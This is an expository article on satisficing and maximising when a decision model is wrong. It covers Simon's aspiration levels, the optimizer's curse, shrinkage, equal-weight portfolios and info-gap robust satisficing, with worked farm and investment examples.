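# Satisficing and maximising when the model is wrong

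## What maximising, satisficing and model error mean

Satisficing means accepting an option because it is good enough, without requiring it to be the best. The social scientist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s by combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He contrasted it with maximising, the usual standard of rational choice in economics. A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of an option's possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. A satisficer accepts an option once it reaches a set threshold.

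Maximising and satisficing both use a model, which is whatever the decision maker assumes about the options, their probabilities and their payoffs. The environment is what is actually the case. Model error is any difference between the model and the environment that affects what a choice yields. Because of model error, the option with the highest value in the model may not be the most valuable one in the environment.

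Suppose a small firm needs a van and looks at three, A, B and C, in that order. The figures show what each van is worth to the firm minus its purchase price, in thousands of pounds.

| Van | Value in the model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 4 |

A maximiser buys C, expecting 10, and receives 4. A satisficer with a threshold of 6 buys A without looking at the other two and receives 7. If the model had been right, the maximiser would have received 10, which is 3 more than the satisficer.

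The satisficer missed the best van, B, and avoided the worst, C, partly by luck. If the firm had looked at C first, the satisficer would have bought it too, since its estimate of 10 is above the threshold of 6. A threshold makes the firm less likely to buy the model's top-ranked option, which helps when the model tends to be wrong about the options it ranks highest, but it does not detect bad estimates.

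### Simon's proposal

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) starts with how much maximising requires. The decision maker must attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs in a single consistent order, and know the probabilities. Simon knew of no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in choices that are at all complex.

His alternative starts with a cruder payoff that takes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might settle on 15,000 dollars as the dividing line. The decision maker then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and where options turn up one at a time, takes the first that qualifies. (The condition on *all* outcomes makes this a more cautious rule than the van buyer's, which used a single estimate for each van.)

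Simon himself raised the obvious objection that 16,000 and 25,000 dollars may both be very satisfactory prices, but a rational seller would still prefer 25,000. He replied that the seller may have to answer each offer before the next one comes, and so never face the two together. He also pointed out that extra money may matter so little beyond a certain point that a payoff with a single step is a fair approximation. These replies make a threshold a tolerable substitute for maximising in some situations, though not a better method, and it requires far less calculation. When Simon tried the approach on two middle-game chess positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines, although a sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations.

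Simon called the threshold the aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options prove easy to find and falls when they prove scarce, so if no available option meets it, it tends to fall until one does. In an appendix, Simon derived the acceptance price that maximises the expected proceeds of the house sale, but the calculation requires virtually the whole probability distribution of future offers. He suggested that a seller without that information will start with a high acceptance price, watch the offers that come in and adjust the price.

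Simon did not name any of this in the 1955 paper. He introduced the word "satisficing" in a companion paper in 1956, where he showed that an organism with very limited mental powers could keep itself fed by following a well-adapted rule of this kind.

After years of building decision tools for businesses, Simon drew the contrast differently in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978). He described two ways of coping with a problem too hard to solve exactly. One can simplify one's picture of the world until the optimum is computable, or keep a more realistic picture and settle for a satisfactory solution. He said that neither approach dominates the other in general.

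Simon's example of simplifying came from factory planning. A company facing uncertain orders wants steady production and employment, and holds stock to achieve this. The full problem often took too much computation to solve, so Simon and his co-workers assumed that all the costs were quadratic, meaning that they grow with the square of the deviation from some ideal level. Under that assumption the best decision rule is a simple linear formula that uses only the expected value of future sales, not their spread. The formula is optimal for a company with quadratic costs but at best satisfactory for a real one, and Simon was willing to call this satisficing as well. One could equally call it maximising with a model that its builders know to be wrong.

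### A stopping rule, an objective and a criterion

The word "satisficing" has since come to cover several quite different procedures. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of work in economics, psychology and management and found that wide and varied use of the term had left a fragmented understanding of it. Questions about model error require distinguishing three meanings.

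Satisficing can be a stopping rule, where the decision-maker searches until an option reaches the threshold and then takes it. If nothing qualifies within a fixed period, the decision-maker lowers the threshold and keeps searching.

Satisficing can also be an objective, in which exceeding the level adds no value. Every outcome at or above the level has a payoff of 1, and every other outcome has a payoff of 0. An option's expected value is then its probability of reaching the level, so a decision maker with this objective examines all the options and chooses the one with the highest probability. Artinger and colleagues trace the idea to a 1968 model by Karl Borch of a decision maker who tries to minimise the probability of bankruptcy. They find it coarse because it values a narrow success and a large one equally, and they point to a later model by Diecidue and van de Ven that keeps ordinary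 expected utility and adds a bonus for the probability of success and a penalty for the probability of failure. In both versions the decision maker is still maximising, but with an unusual payoff.

Finally, satisficing can be a criterion for comparing options by how much error they can tolerate. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision*, proposed "robust satisficing" as a standard of rational choice for situations where trying to maximise may be self-deceptive. The decision maker settles what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. The good-enough outcome is used here to compare options, not to end a search.

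The example of a farmer who needs to earn 100 to cover the rent can show how much these procedures differ. She studies four crops in the order listed in the table. Each crop either succeeds or fails, and the last column shows how far its chance of success would have to fall to bring its expected value down to 100.

| Crop | Earns if it succeeds | Earns if it fails | Chance of success in the model | Expected value | Margin for error |
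|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 130 | 60 | 0.60 | 102 | 0.03 |
| Wheat | 110 | 20 | 0.95 | 105.5 | 0.06 |
| Maize | 200 | 0 | 0.80 | 160 | 0.30 |
| Vegetables | 400 | 0 | 0.45 | 180 | 0.20 |

Under a stopping rule with a target expected value of 100, she plants barley, because it comes first and its expected value is 102. If she cares only about making the rent, she plants wheat, which reaches 100 with probability 0.95. If she satisfices robustly, she plants maize, whose chance of success could be up to 0.30 lower than she thinks without its expected value falling below the target. If she maximises, she plants vegetables.

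Two of these answers depend more on the setup than they appear to. Barley wins only because of when she considers it; if she considered vegetables first, the stopping rule would choose them, as the maximiser does. Maize wins because the table treats an error of 0.1 as equally plausible for every crop. If she had grown vegetables for twenty years and never tried maize, vegetables could easily win instead.

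In the farmer's table, maize has the largest margin for error, but wheat has the best odds. Writers on robust satisficing like to connect the two, and the lecture notes *Paradox of Choice* (2018) treat robust satisficing as a proxy for the probability of survival. The table shows that any such link holds only under certain conditions.

### Four ways for a model to be wrong

The mildest kind of model error is noise. The farmer estimates each crop's value from a few trial plots, and by chance each estimate is somewhat too high or too low. Noisy estimates can still be right on average, and more plots will shrink the errors.

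A model's probability distribution can be wrong because the data came from the wrong place, or because the decision maker assumed a convenient shape for it. More data from the same wrong place will not help, and careful calculation will give a precise answer to the wrong problem. In the worst case, even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Artinger and colleagues use "ambiguity" for situations in which the decision maker can list every outcome but lacks the probabilities, and "uncertainty" for those in which nobody could write the list in advance. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are a foundation of modern expected-utility theory, gave planning a picnic as an example of uncertainty in this sense, and on their reading he thought the theory should not be applied to it.

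The environment can also change, so the farmer's figures may have been accurate for the decade in which she collected them but be out of date by the next. Old data help average out noise, but using them adds error once the environment has changed. Simon's moving threshold is one response. It adjusts to recent experience and needs no forecast of how the environment will change, though it can only react after the change has begun.

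The remaining kind of model error is a wrong objective, where the payoffs are mistaken even though the predictions may be perfect. Simon came across a case in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two agencies that jointly ran the city's playgrounds appeared to agree on the programme's aims, but they fought continually over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Nobody could measure how much either activity contributed to the common aim. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green oasis, the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play together with adult help, and each judged spending by that narrower goal. Simon's lecture describes a general pattern in which organisations that cannot connect their actions to their real goals judge decisions by subordinate goals that they can connect to them. A maximiser given only the public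 works goal would aim for immaculate lawns, and better forecasts would help it produce them more efficiently without correcting the goal.

These errors often come together. They still need separate treatment, because a threshold that guards against one may do nothing about another.

### The case for maximising when the model is right

If the model is right and computation uses no time or other resources, no rule has a higher expected value than maximising. Let $V(a)$ be the real expected value of option $a$. The maximiser picks an option $a^*$ with $V(a^*) \geq V(a)$ for every $a$. The expected value of any other rule, including one that picks at random, is a weighted average of the values $V(a)$, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. When options arrive over time, the same argument applies to whole plans, and the best plan may include a threshold, such as Simon's optimal acceptance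 price.

If missing the rent means eviction, money is a poor measure of the farmer's payoffs, and a correct model would give a much lower value to every outcome below 100. Expected-utility theory allows for this, so her fear of losing her land is not a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out three conditions on a person's preferences among gambles that together guarantee a scale of value, called utility, on which those preferences rank gambles by expected value. The person must be able to rank all gambles consistently, no gamble may be infinitely better than another, and mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse their order.

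Free computation is a strong assumption. Savage noted that to comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate that digit, even if the work cost more than the prize. The rules of chess are fixed and public, so a player's model of the game can be flawless, but the player still can't calculate the best move because there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. This is a limit on calculation, not a model error, though it often leads people to use simplified models, which do contain errors.

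Artinger and colleagues make much the same distinction. Optimisation is the benchmark when the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, and satisficing typically falls short of it. But satisficing can do better than more complex strategies when nobody can determine the best action, and they want competitive tests on fresh data to settle whether it does.

### What counts as doing better

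Suppose the farmer's model overestimates each crop's chance of success by 0.25. The crops then compare as follows.

| Crop | Real expected value | Worst outcome | Chance of reaching 100 | Regret | Satisficing regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 84.5 | 60 | 0.35 | 25.5 | 15.5 |
| Wheat | 83 | 20 | 0.70 | 27 | 17 |
| Maize | 110 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 80 | 0 | 0.20 | 30 | 20 |

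The maximiser's vegetables now have the lowest expected value of the four crops. Even barley, which she would have planted only because it came first, does slightly better. Which crop she should have planted depends on the measure. Maize has the highest expected value in the real environment, wheat has the best chance of covering the rent, and barley has the least bad outcome.

"Worst case" is ambiguous. It can mean the worst outcome an option might produce, which is how Simon's paper states the classical max-min rule, and barley is then the better choice. It can also mean an option's lowest expected value across all the environments the decision maker takes seriously. If the chances of success might be anywhere from 0 to 0.25 below the model's, the table shows that lowest value, and maize is the better choice.

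Regret is the expected shortfall of a rule against always taking the truly best option. If $v(a)$ is the real expected value of option $a$, $v^*$ is the highest of these values, and the rule takes option $a_t$ at time $t$, then regret over $T$ choices is

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(v^* - v(a_t)\right)\right].$$

Within a single environment, this measure ranks rules exactly as expected value does, because it subtracts each rule's total from the same fixed sum. It differs from expected value when rules are compared across several environments, because a poor result then counts for less where nothing better was available.

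Satisficing regret replaces the best option with the threshold $\tau$ and gives no credit for exceeding it:

$$S_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(0,\ \tau - v(a_t)\right)\right].$$

Regret and satisficing regret can differ widely. If the farmer's original model had been right and she had planted maize every year, her regret against vegetables would have grown by 20 every year, while her satisficing regret against a threshold of 100 would have stayed at zero. It could stay at zero only because the threshold was realisable, meaning that at least one available option reached it. If she had set the threshold at 200, every crop would have fallen short every year.

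## Why the best-looking option disappoints, and when it is the wrong choice

Noise is the mildest kind of model error, but it does more harm when someone uses noisy estimates to choose between options. Suppose all the farmer's crop estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average. The estimate for the crop she picks will still tend to be too high, because a crop is more likely to rank first if its trial plots had a lucky year.

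Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They called the gap between the chosen option's estimated value and its actual value "disappointment". The optimiser's curse resembles the better-known winner's curse, in which the firm that wins an auction has probably overestimated the prize, but it can affect a single person choosing from a list, without rival bidders.

### How choosing the highest estimate creates bias

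Let $v_i$ be the real value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its unbiased estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate $c$, for chosen, and the truly best option $b$. Then

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\geq\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\geq\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is worth at least as much as $c$, and the second because $c$ has the highest estimate. Since the estimate of $b$ is unbiased, the right-hand term averages zero, so the average disappointment on the left cannot be negative. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

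To see how large the effect can be, suppose that $n$ options are all worth exactly 0 and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment is then the average of the largest of $n$ draws. With two draws, $x$ and $y$, the larger is

$$\max(x,y) = \frac{x+y}{2} + \frac{|x-y|}{2}.$$

The first part averages 0. The difference $x-y$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so its absolute value averages $2/\sqrt\pi$, and half of that is $1/\sqrt\pi$, or about 0.56. For larger $n$, the highest estimate is below $x$ only if all $n$ estimates are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single draw is below $x$. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, and its average is

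$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a single draw. Numerical integration gives these values:

| Number of options | Average disappointment, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If a firm's estimates are typically off by £10,000 and it picks the best-looking of 100 equally good projects, it will overestimate that project's value by about £25,000 on average.

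Errors that all the estimates share do less damage. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing one oil field all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. A wrong guess raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it has little effect on which plan ranks first.

Real differences between the options also reduce the disappointment, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They considered three options worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, again with an error of 1. The paper put the average disappointment at 0.22 for $\Delta = 1$. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) traced that figure to a mistake in their simulation and replaced it with 0.54. (Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the old numbers.)

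| $\Delta$ | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

### Disappointment is not yet a mistake

A maximiser can be disappointed every time and still be choosing as well as anyone could. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast, and that the decision behind it may still be good. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) traces the mathematics to 1950, when Raj Bahadur studied the choice among several normal populations with the same variance. He showed that no rule that treats the populations impartially can do better than picking the one with the highest sample average.

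Adding and subtracting $v_b$ separates the forecast from the decision:

$$\hat v_c - v_c = (\hat v_c - v_b) + (v_b - v_c).$$

The last bracket is the regret from this one choice. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use this identity to compare ways of correcting the results of experiments in which a company tries two versions of something and adopts the better one. In their simulations, several corrections gave better forecasts than the raw result. But Berman and colleagues recommend the uncorrected estimates for minimising regret whenever the two versions really differ. The estimates had equal variance, as in Bahadur's problem.

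Suppose a satisficer looks at the three options worth $-1$, 0 and 1 in random order, with a threshold of 0 that it lowers only if nothing qualifies. It finds the best option about 62% of the time, against 73% for the maximiser, because it often stops before seeing the best one.

Satisficers are disappointed too. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) points out that anyone who accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold will overestimate it on average. If every option is worth 0, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 1, the accepted estimate averages about 1.53, almost the same as the average for the highest of ten estimates. But the satisficer's overestimate depends on the height of the threshold and doesn't grow with the number of options.

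### A case where the highest estimate is the wrong pick

The best-looking option can be the wrong choice when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose the farmer is choosing among twenty seed varieties. She has grown ten of them for years and knows that each is worth exactly 1. The other ten are new and worth 0, but she has only a small trial of each, and her estimates of them are unbiased with a standard deviation of 2.

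If she takes the highest estimate, she picks a familiar variety only when all ten new ones have estimates below 1. Each estimate is below 1 with probability $\Phi(0.5) = 0.691$, so the chance that all ten are is $0.691^{10}$, or about 2.5%. On average she expects to receive about 3.1 but receives 0.025.

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 that checks varieties in random order accepts any familiar variety it meets and accepts a new one with probability 0.326. If $K$ of the new varieties have estimates above the threshold, there are $10+K$ acceptable varieties, and each is equally likely to come first. The chance of ending with a good one is therefore the average of $10/(10+K)$ over the possible values of $K$, which is about 76%.

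Choosing a variety at random would succeed 50% of the time, so much of the satisficer's lead comes from not seeking out the highest estimate. The lead also depends on where the threshold is set. A threshold of 1.1 would exclude every good variety, and the satisficer would do about as badly as the maximiser.

The example also has noise only on the bad options. If the new varieties were worth 1 and the familiar ones 0, the maximiser would pick a bad one less than once in 100,000 tries.

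### Shrinking each estimate

The farmer could also keep maximising but stop treating all her estimates as equally reliable. Shrinkage means pulling an estimate towards a typical value, and pulling harder the noisier it is. If real values are spread around an average $m$ with standard deviation $s$, and estimate $i$ has an error of standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the usual formula is

$$\tilde v_i = m + w_i(\hat v_i - m), \qquad w_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}.$$

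With normal distributions, $\tilde v_i$ is the option's expected real value given its estimate. Across the twenty varieties, $m$ and $s$ are both 0.5. The familiar varieties have no error, so they keep their value of 1. For the new ones, $w_i$ is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06, so an estimate of 3 shrinks to 0.65. A new variety would need an estimate above 9 to outrank a familiar one, which happens in about one choice in 30,000. If the farmer also knows that every variety is worth either 0 or 1, no uncertain variety can have an expected value as high as 1, so she always picks a good one.

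| Rule | Chance of picking a good variety |
|---|---|
| Maximiser using raw estimates | 2.5% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 | 76% |
| Maximiser using shrunken estimates | practically 100% |

So the satisficer beat the first maximiser only because that maximiser ignored the error in its estimates. Smith and Winkler recommended this kind of Bayesian adjustment, which also removes the disappointment. The shrunken value already accounts for the estimate's unreliability, so choosing the highest one adds no further bias, provided that $m$, $s$ and $\sigma_i$ are right.

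Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when all the errors have the same size and the farmer starts with the same expectations for every option, because every estimate then moves the same fraction of the way towards the same point. This is why the highest raw estimate was the best pick in Bahadur's problem.

The right ranking also depends on what the chooser wants. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, studied how to list the top fraction of a large set, such as the genes most strongly linked to a disease. Ranking by raw estimates listed too many items with noisy estimates, while ranking by shrunken averages listed too many with precise ones. They did better by ranking items by their probability of being above a high cut-off, which makes satisficing the objective. No method can recover information lost to noise, however. Gu and Koenker found that when the errors are about as large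 as the real differences, and both are normally distributed, even a chooser who knows all the distributions has little better than even odds that a selected item belongs in the top group.

### When the size of the errors is unknown

Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires somebody to supply the probability distributions. The farmer may know that her estimates of the new varieties are noisy but not how noisy. The next table shows how often she picks a good variety if she shrinks those estimates using the wrong error size, when the true size is still 2.

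| Error size she assumes for the new varieties | Chance of picking a good variety |
|---|---|
| 2 | practically 100% |
| 1.5 | 97% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0 | 2.5% |

The satisficer's 76% doesn't change, because its rule doesn't use error sizes. Shrinkage still does better than the satisficer as long as she assumes an error of at least about 1.2, which means she can underestimate the noise by up to 40%. Overestimating how much real values vary has the same effect as underestimating the noise, since only the ratio of the two matters for the new varieties.

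She does worse if she cannot tell which estimates are noisy. If she assumes the same error for all twenty, she shrinks them all equally. Her forecast becomes more modest, but the ranking doesn't change, so she is back to 2.5%. A second trial of each variety would help, because the two results would differ by about 2.3 on average for a new variety and agree for a familiar one.

Large organisations can learn error sizes and typical values from their own records. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, estimate the spread of real effects from past experiments at Meta. They worry that a mistaken spread would make them shrink large, genuine effects too much, so their formula replaces $s^2$ with $((\hat v_i - m)^2 + s^2)/4$, which leaves extreme estimates almost untouched. In the farmer's case that protection backfires, because all the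 extreme estimates are noise. With the same $m$ and $s$ as before, the formula would lead her to a good variety only about 38% of the time, half as often as the satisficer. (Mudd and colleagues designed it to estimate the effects of changes that a company has already selected, which is a different job.)

Like a threshold, selecting the same proportion from each group can protect a chooser who doesn't know the error sizes. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) modelled an employer choosing among candidates from two groups. Real ability has the same distribution in both groups, and the estimates of it are unbiased but noisier for one group. An employer who hires fewer than half the candidates by taking the highest estimates will hire too many from the noisier group. Hiring the same proportion of each group always raised the average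 ability of those hired. The employer needs to know which group each candidate belongs to, but not which group's estimates are noisier or by how much.

### Bias and variance

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in 2009 that simple rules can predict better than complicated ones because they are less sensitive to accidents in the data. Their argument rests on a standard result in statistics, which splits the average squared error of an estimate into two parts:

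$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{estimate} - v)^2\right] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the estimate is from the real value on average, and variance measures how much it would change from one sample to another. (When the task is to predict a fresh observation, there is a third part for noise that no method can remove.)

The farmer's new varieties show how bias and variance trade off. Her raw estimates have no bias and a variance of 4, so their average squared error is 4. If she ignored the trials and estimated 0.5 for every new variety, she would have a bias of 0.5 and no variance, and the average squared error would be only 0.25. The best shrinkage lowers it slightly further, to 0.235, so she could get nearly all of the benefit of shrinkage by ignoring the trials.

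This advantage disappears as data accumulate. Averaging $k$ trials reduces the variance to $4/k$, but the bias of a fixed guess stays the same. The raw average is as accurate as a fixed guess of 0.5 at sixteen trials, and more accurate after that. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake from the start to ignore what she knows about the *familiar* varieties.

Fitting a complicated model also means choosing the best-looking option, because the fitting procedure searches many settings and keeps those that match the sample best. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimiser's curse to overfitting, the tendency of such models to perform worse on new data than on the data used to fit them. A rule with fewer adjustable settings gives noise fewer ways to affect the result. But a rule can have few settings without using a threshold, and a satisficer that compares noisy estimates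 with a badly placed threshold can still have plenty of bias and variance.

### Equal weights against optimised portfolios

The best-known test of these ideas comes from investment. In the standard mean-variance approach, an investor estimates each asset's average return, how much that return fluctuates and how closely it moves with the others, then calculates the mix with the best balance of return and risk. In the simple alternative, called 1/N, the investor splits the money equally among the N assets and estimates nothing.

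*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 models on seven sets of returns. The models were the basic mean-variance calculation and extensions designed to reduce the effect of estimation error, including some that use shrinkage. In this out-of-sample test, each model set its portfolio using only past returns, and the comparison used the returns that followed.

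No model consistently beat 1/N on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or turnover. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The certainty-equivalent return is the guaranteed return an investor would accept in exchange for the risky portfolio, and turnover is the amount of trading a strategy requires. DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that estimation error more than cancelled the gains from optimal diversification.

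They also calculated that, in conditions like those in the US stock market, the mean-variance models would need around 3,000 months of returns to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and around 6,000 months with 50. Gigerenzer, quoted in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, converted the second figure to five hundred years and added that the same stocks and the same stock market would still have to exist.

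The requirement is so large because the optimiser's inputs are hard to estimate. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ten years of data give its average with a standard error of 0.46 points a month, or about 5.5 points a year. Average returns often differ between assets by less than that. For 50 assets the investor must also estimate 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. The optimiser then puts the most money into assets whose estimates look unusually good, and those estimates are the most likely to be wrong.

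The study is evidence for simplicity, not for satisficing, because an investor who uses 1/N has no threshold. A mean-variance maximiser would also choose equal weights if they believed that all the assets had the same average return, variance and correlations. One could therefore describe the 1/N investor as a maximiser who has shrunk their estimates all the way to common values.

Defenders of optimisation replied that the models had been given poor inputs. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argued that the trouble lay in estimating expected returns from short, recent samples. In its tests, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights when the estimates came from longer histories, or even from plain but plausible assumptions. An article in Benefits Canada, a magazine for pension managers, cited that paper and complained that 1/N ignores essential knowledge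 about investments. This reply does not refute the original result for an investor who has only ten years of returns and no other information. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with the same strategies and found equal weights still hard to beat.

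## Choosing the option that tolerates the largest error

To shrink an estimate properly, the farmer needs some idea of how large its error is likely to be. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for decisions in which nobody can say how likely errors of different sizes are. An "info-gap" is the gap between what someone knows and what they would need to know to decide reliably. The theory makes robust satisficing precise by measuring how much error each option can tolerate, as the margins for error in the farmer's first crop table did.

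### The robustness function

Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, combines a target, a model of how results depend on the decision, and a description of possible errors that doesn't assign them probabilities. The description starts from an estimate of whatever is uncertain, which can be one number, a list of numbers or a probability distribution. The decision maker places a family of sets $U(h)$ around the estimate, one for every $h \geq 0$. $U(0)$ contains only the estimate, and each set contains all the sets with smaller $h$. Usually there is no largest set, because the decision maker doesn't claim to know how wrong the estimate could be.

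Let $R(a,u)$ be the result of option $a$ if the uncertain quantity turns out to be $u$, and let $r$ be the target. The robustness of the option is

$$\rho(a,r) = \max\left\{h : \min_{u \in U(h)} R(a,u) \geq r\right\}.$$

For each size of error, the inner minimum is the worst result the option could produce. The option's robustness is the largest error at which that result still meets the target.

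In the simplest case, the uncertain quantity is the value of each option. Option $i$ has an estimated value $\hat v_i$ and an error scale $\sigma_i$, which is what counts as one unit of error for that option. At error size $h$ its value could be as low as $\hat v_i - h\sigma_i$. Setting this equal to the target and solving for $h$ gives

$$\rho_i(r) = \frac{\hat v_i - r}{\sigma_i}$$

if the target is no higher than the estimate, and zero otherwise.

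If the target equals the option's estimated value, the top of the fraction is zero and so is the robustness. The slightest unfavourable error would make the option miss the target. Someone who picks the highest estimate and counts on receiving it therefore has no margin for error. Switching to an option with a lower estimate wouldn't help, because its robustness at that target is also zero.

### Two options that change places

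Suppose option A has an estimated value of 10 and an error scale of 4, while option B has an estimated value of 8 and an error scale of 1.

| Target | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are equally robust when $(10-r)/4 = 8-r$, which gives a target of 22/3, or about 7.33. B tolerates more error if the target is lower than this, and A tolerates more if it is higher. A maximiser chooses A whatever the target.

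If both options had the same error scale, A would be more robust at every target below 10, and the robust satisficer would always agree with the maximiser. They can disagree only if A is sufficiently more uncertain than B. If A's error scale is 2, the crossing point falls to 6, and if the scale is 1.25 or less, A is more robust at every positive target. The scales affect the ranking only through their ratio. Doubling both scales halves every robustness in the table but does not move the crossing point.

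Ben-Haim also defines opportuneness, a measure for people who hope for good surprises. It is the smallest error that would make some very good result possible. For a result of 12, A needs half a unit of favourable error and B needs four, so A is the better choice by this measure.

Robust satisficing works well for the farmer's twenty seed varieties if her target is 0.9. She knows each familiar variety is worth exactly 1, so no error can bring it below the target, and its robustness is unlimited. A new variety has finite robustness, however high its estimate. She therefore picks a good variety every time, and unlike a maximiser who shrinks the estimates, she doesn't need to know how noisy the trials were. But a target of 1.1 rules out every familiar variety. She would then pick the new variety with the highest estimate, which is bad about 97% of the time.

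### When the most robust option is also the most likely to succeed

Robustness measures how large an error an option can tolerate, not how likely such an error is. Ben-Haim's "proxy" theorems give conditions under which ranking options by robustness also ranks them by their chance of meeting the target.

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, proves one of these for options like A and B. Write the real value of option $i$ as $\hat v_i + \sigma_i Z_i$, so that $Z_i$ is the error measured in units of the option's own scale. If the target is no higher than the estimate, then

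$$P(v_i \geq r) = P\left(Z_i \geq -\rho_i(r)\right).$$

If $Z_i$ has the same distribution for every option, a more robust option cannot have a lower chance of success. The decision maker doesn't need to know the distribution. For example, if it is normal with a standard deviation of 1, A has an 84% chance of reaching a target of 6, and B has a 98% chance. At a target of 7.5, A's chance is 73% and B's is 69%.

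When the theorem applies, a robust satisficer maximises the chance of reaching the target, as the farmer did when she cared only about the rent, but without calculating that chance. At a target of 6, however, choosing B raises the chance by 14 percentage points but lowers the expected value by 2, so B is worth choosing only if missing the target is bad enough.

The ranking can fail when the errors have different shapes. Suppose A's error is equally likely to be +4 or −4, so A is worth either 14 or 6. B's error is −3 with probability 10% and +1/3 otherwise, so B is worth either 5 or about 8.3. Both errors average zero, and their standard deviations are still 4 and 1. At a target of 6, B is still twice as robust as A, but it misses the target one time in ten, while A always meets it.

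Using the wrong error scales causes the same problem. If A's true scale were below 2 and the errors had the same shape, A would be the more likely of the two to reach 6. Raw estimates that need shrinking also generally violate the condition.

A different theorem in *Info-Gap Economics* covers decisions in which only one number is uncertain. Suppose a higher value of this number improves the result of every option. Each option then reaches the target whenever the number is above some cut-off, and a more robust option has a lower cut-off. The more robust option therefore succeeds whenever a less robust one does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the number's probability distribution.

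This reasoning fails if a result can be either too high or too low. Suppose a central bank wants inflation within 2 percentage points of its goal. Under the first policy, it expects to hit the goal exactly, but each unit of an economic shock moves inflation by 2 points. Under the second, it expects to overshoot by 1 point, and each unit of the same shock moves inflation by 1.1 points.

| Policy | Robustness | Chance of staying within 2 points |
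|---|---|---|
| On the goal, more sensitive | 1 | 68% |
| One point too high, less sensitive | 0.91 | 82% |

The percentages assume a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 1. The less robust policy does better because almost all its risk of missing is on one side, while the other policy can miss on both. Ben-Haim recognises this problem and advises policymakers to decide which direction of error matters more. But his 2020 notes extend the single-number theorem to any way of measuring losses, and the central bank's choice is a counterexample to that version.

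### The argument that robust satisficing is rational

Schwartz and colleagues don't regard robust satisficing as a shortcut for people who can't do better. Their main example is a student choosing between colleges.

1. Many decisions involve uncertainty to which nobody can attach meaningful probabilities. The student doesn't know whether the best biology professor will leave, how much she will care about biology later, or whether she will get along with her roommate.
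2. Maximising expected utility requires probabilities. If she invents them, the calculation is unreliable and may give her false confidence.
3. She can compare how much error each college tolerates without using probabilities. If Brown has three biologists in her field and Swarthmore has one, she can still study the subject at Brown after a departure.
4. More time or computing power would not produce the missing probabilities, so the difficulty lies in the environment and not in her abilities.

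They conclude that the student should choose the most robust college if she wants a good-enough education. Premise 4 separates their view from that of Simon, whose decision maker would maximise if the calculation were manageable. They think the student should satisfice robustly however clever she is.

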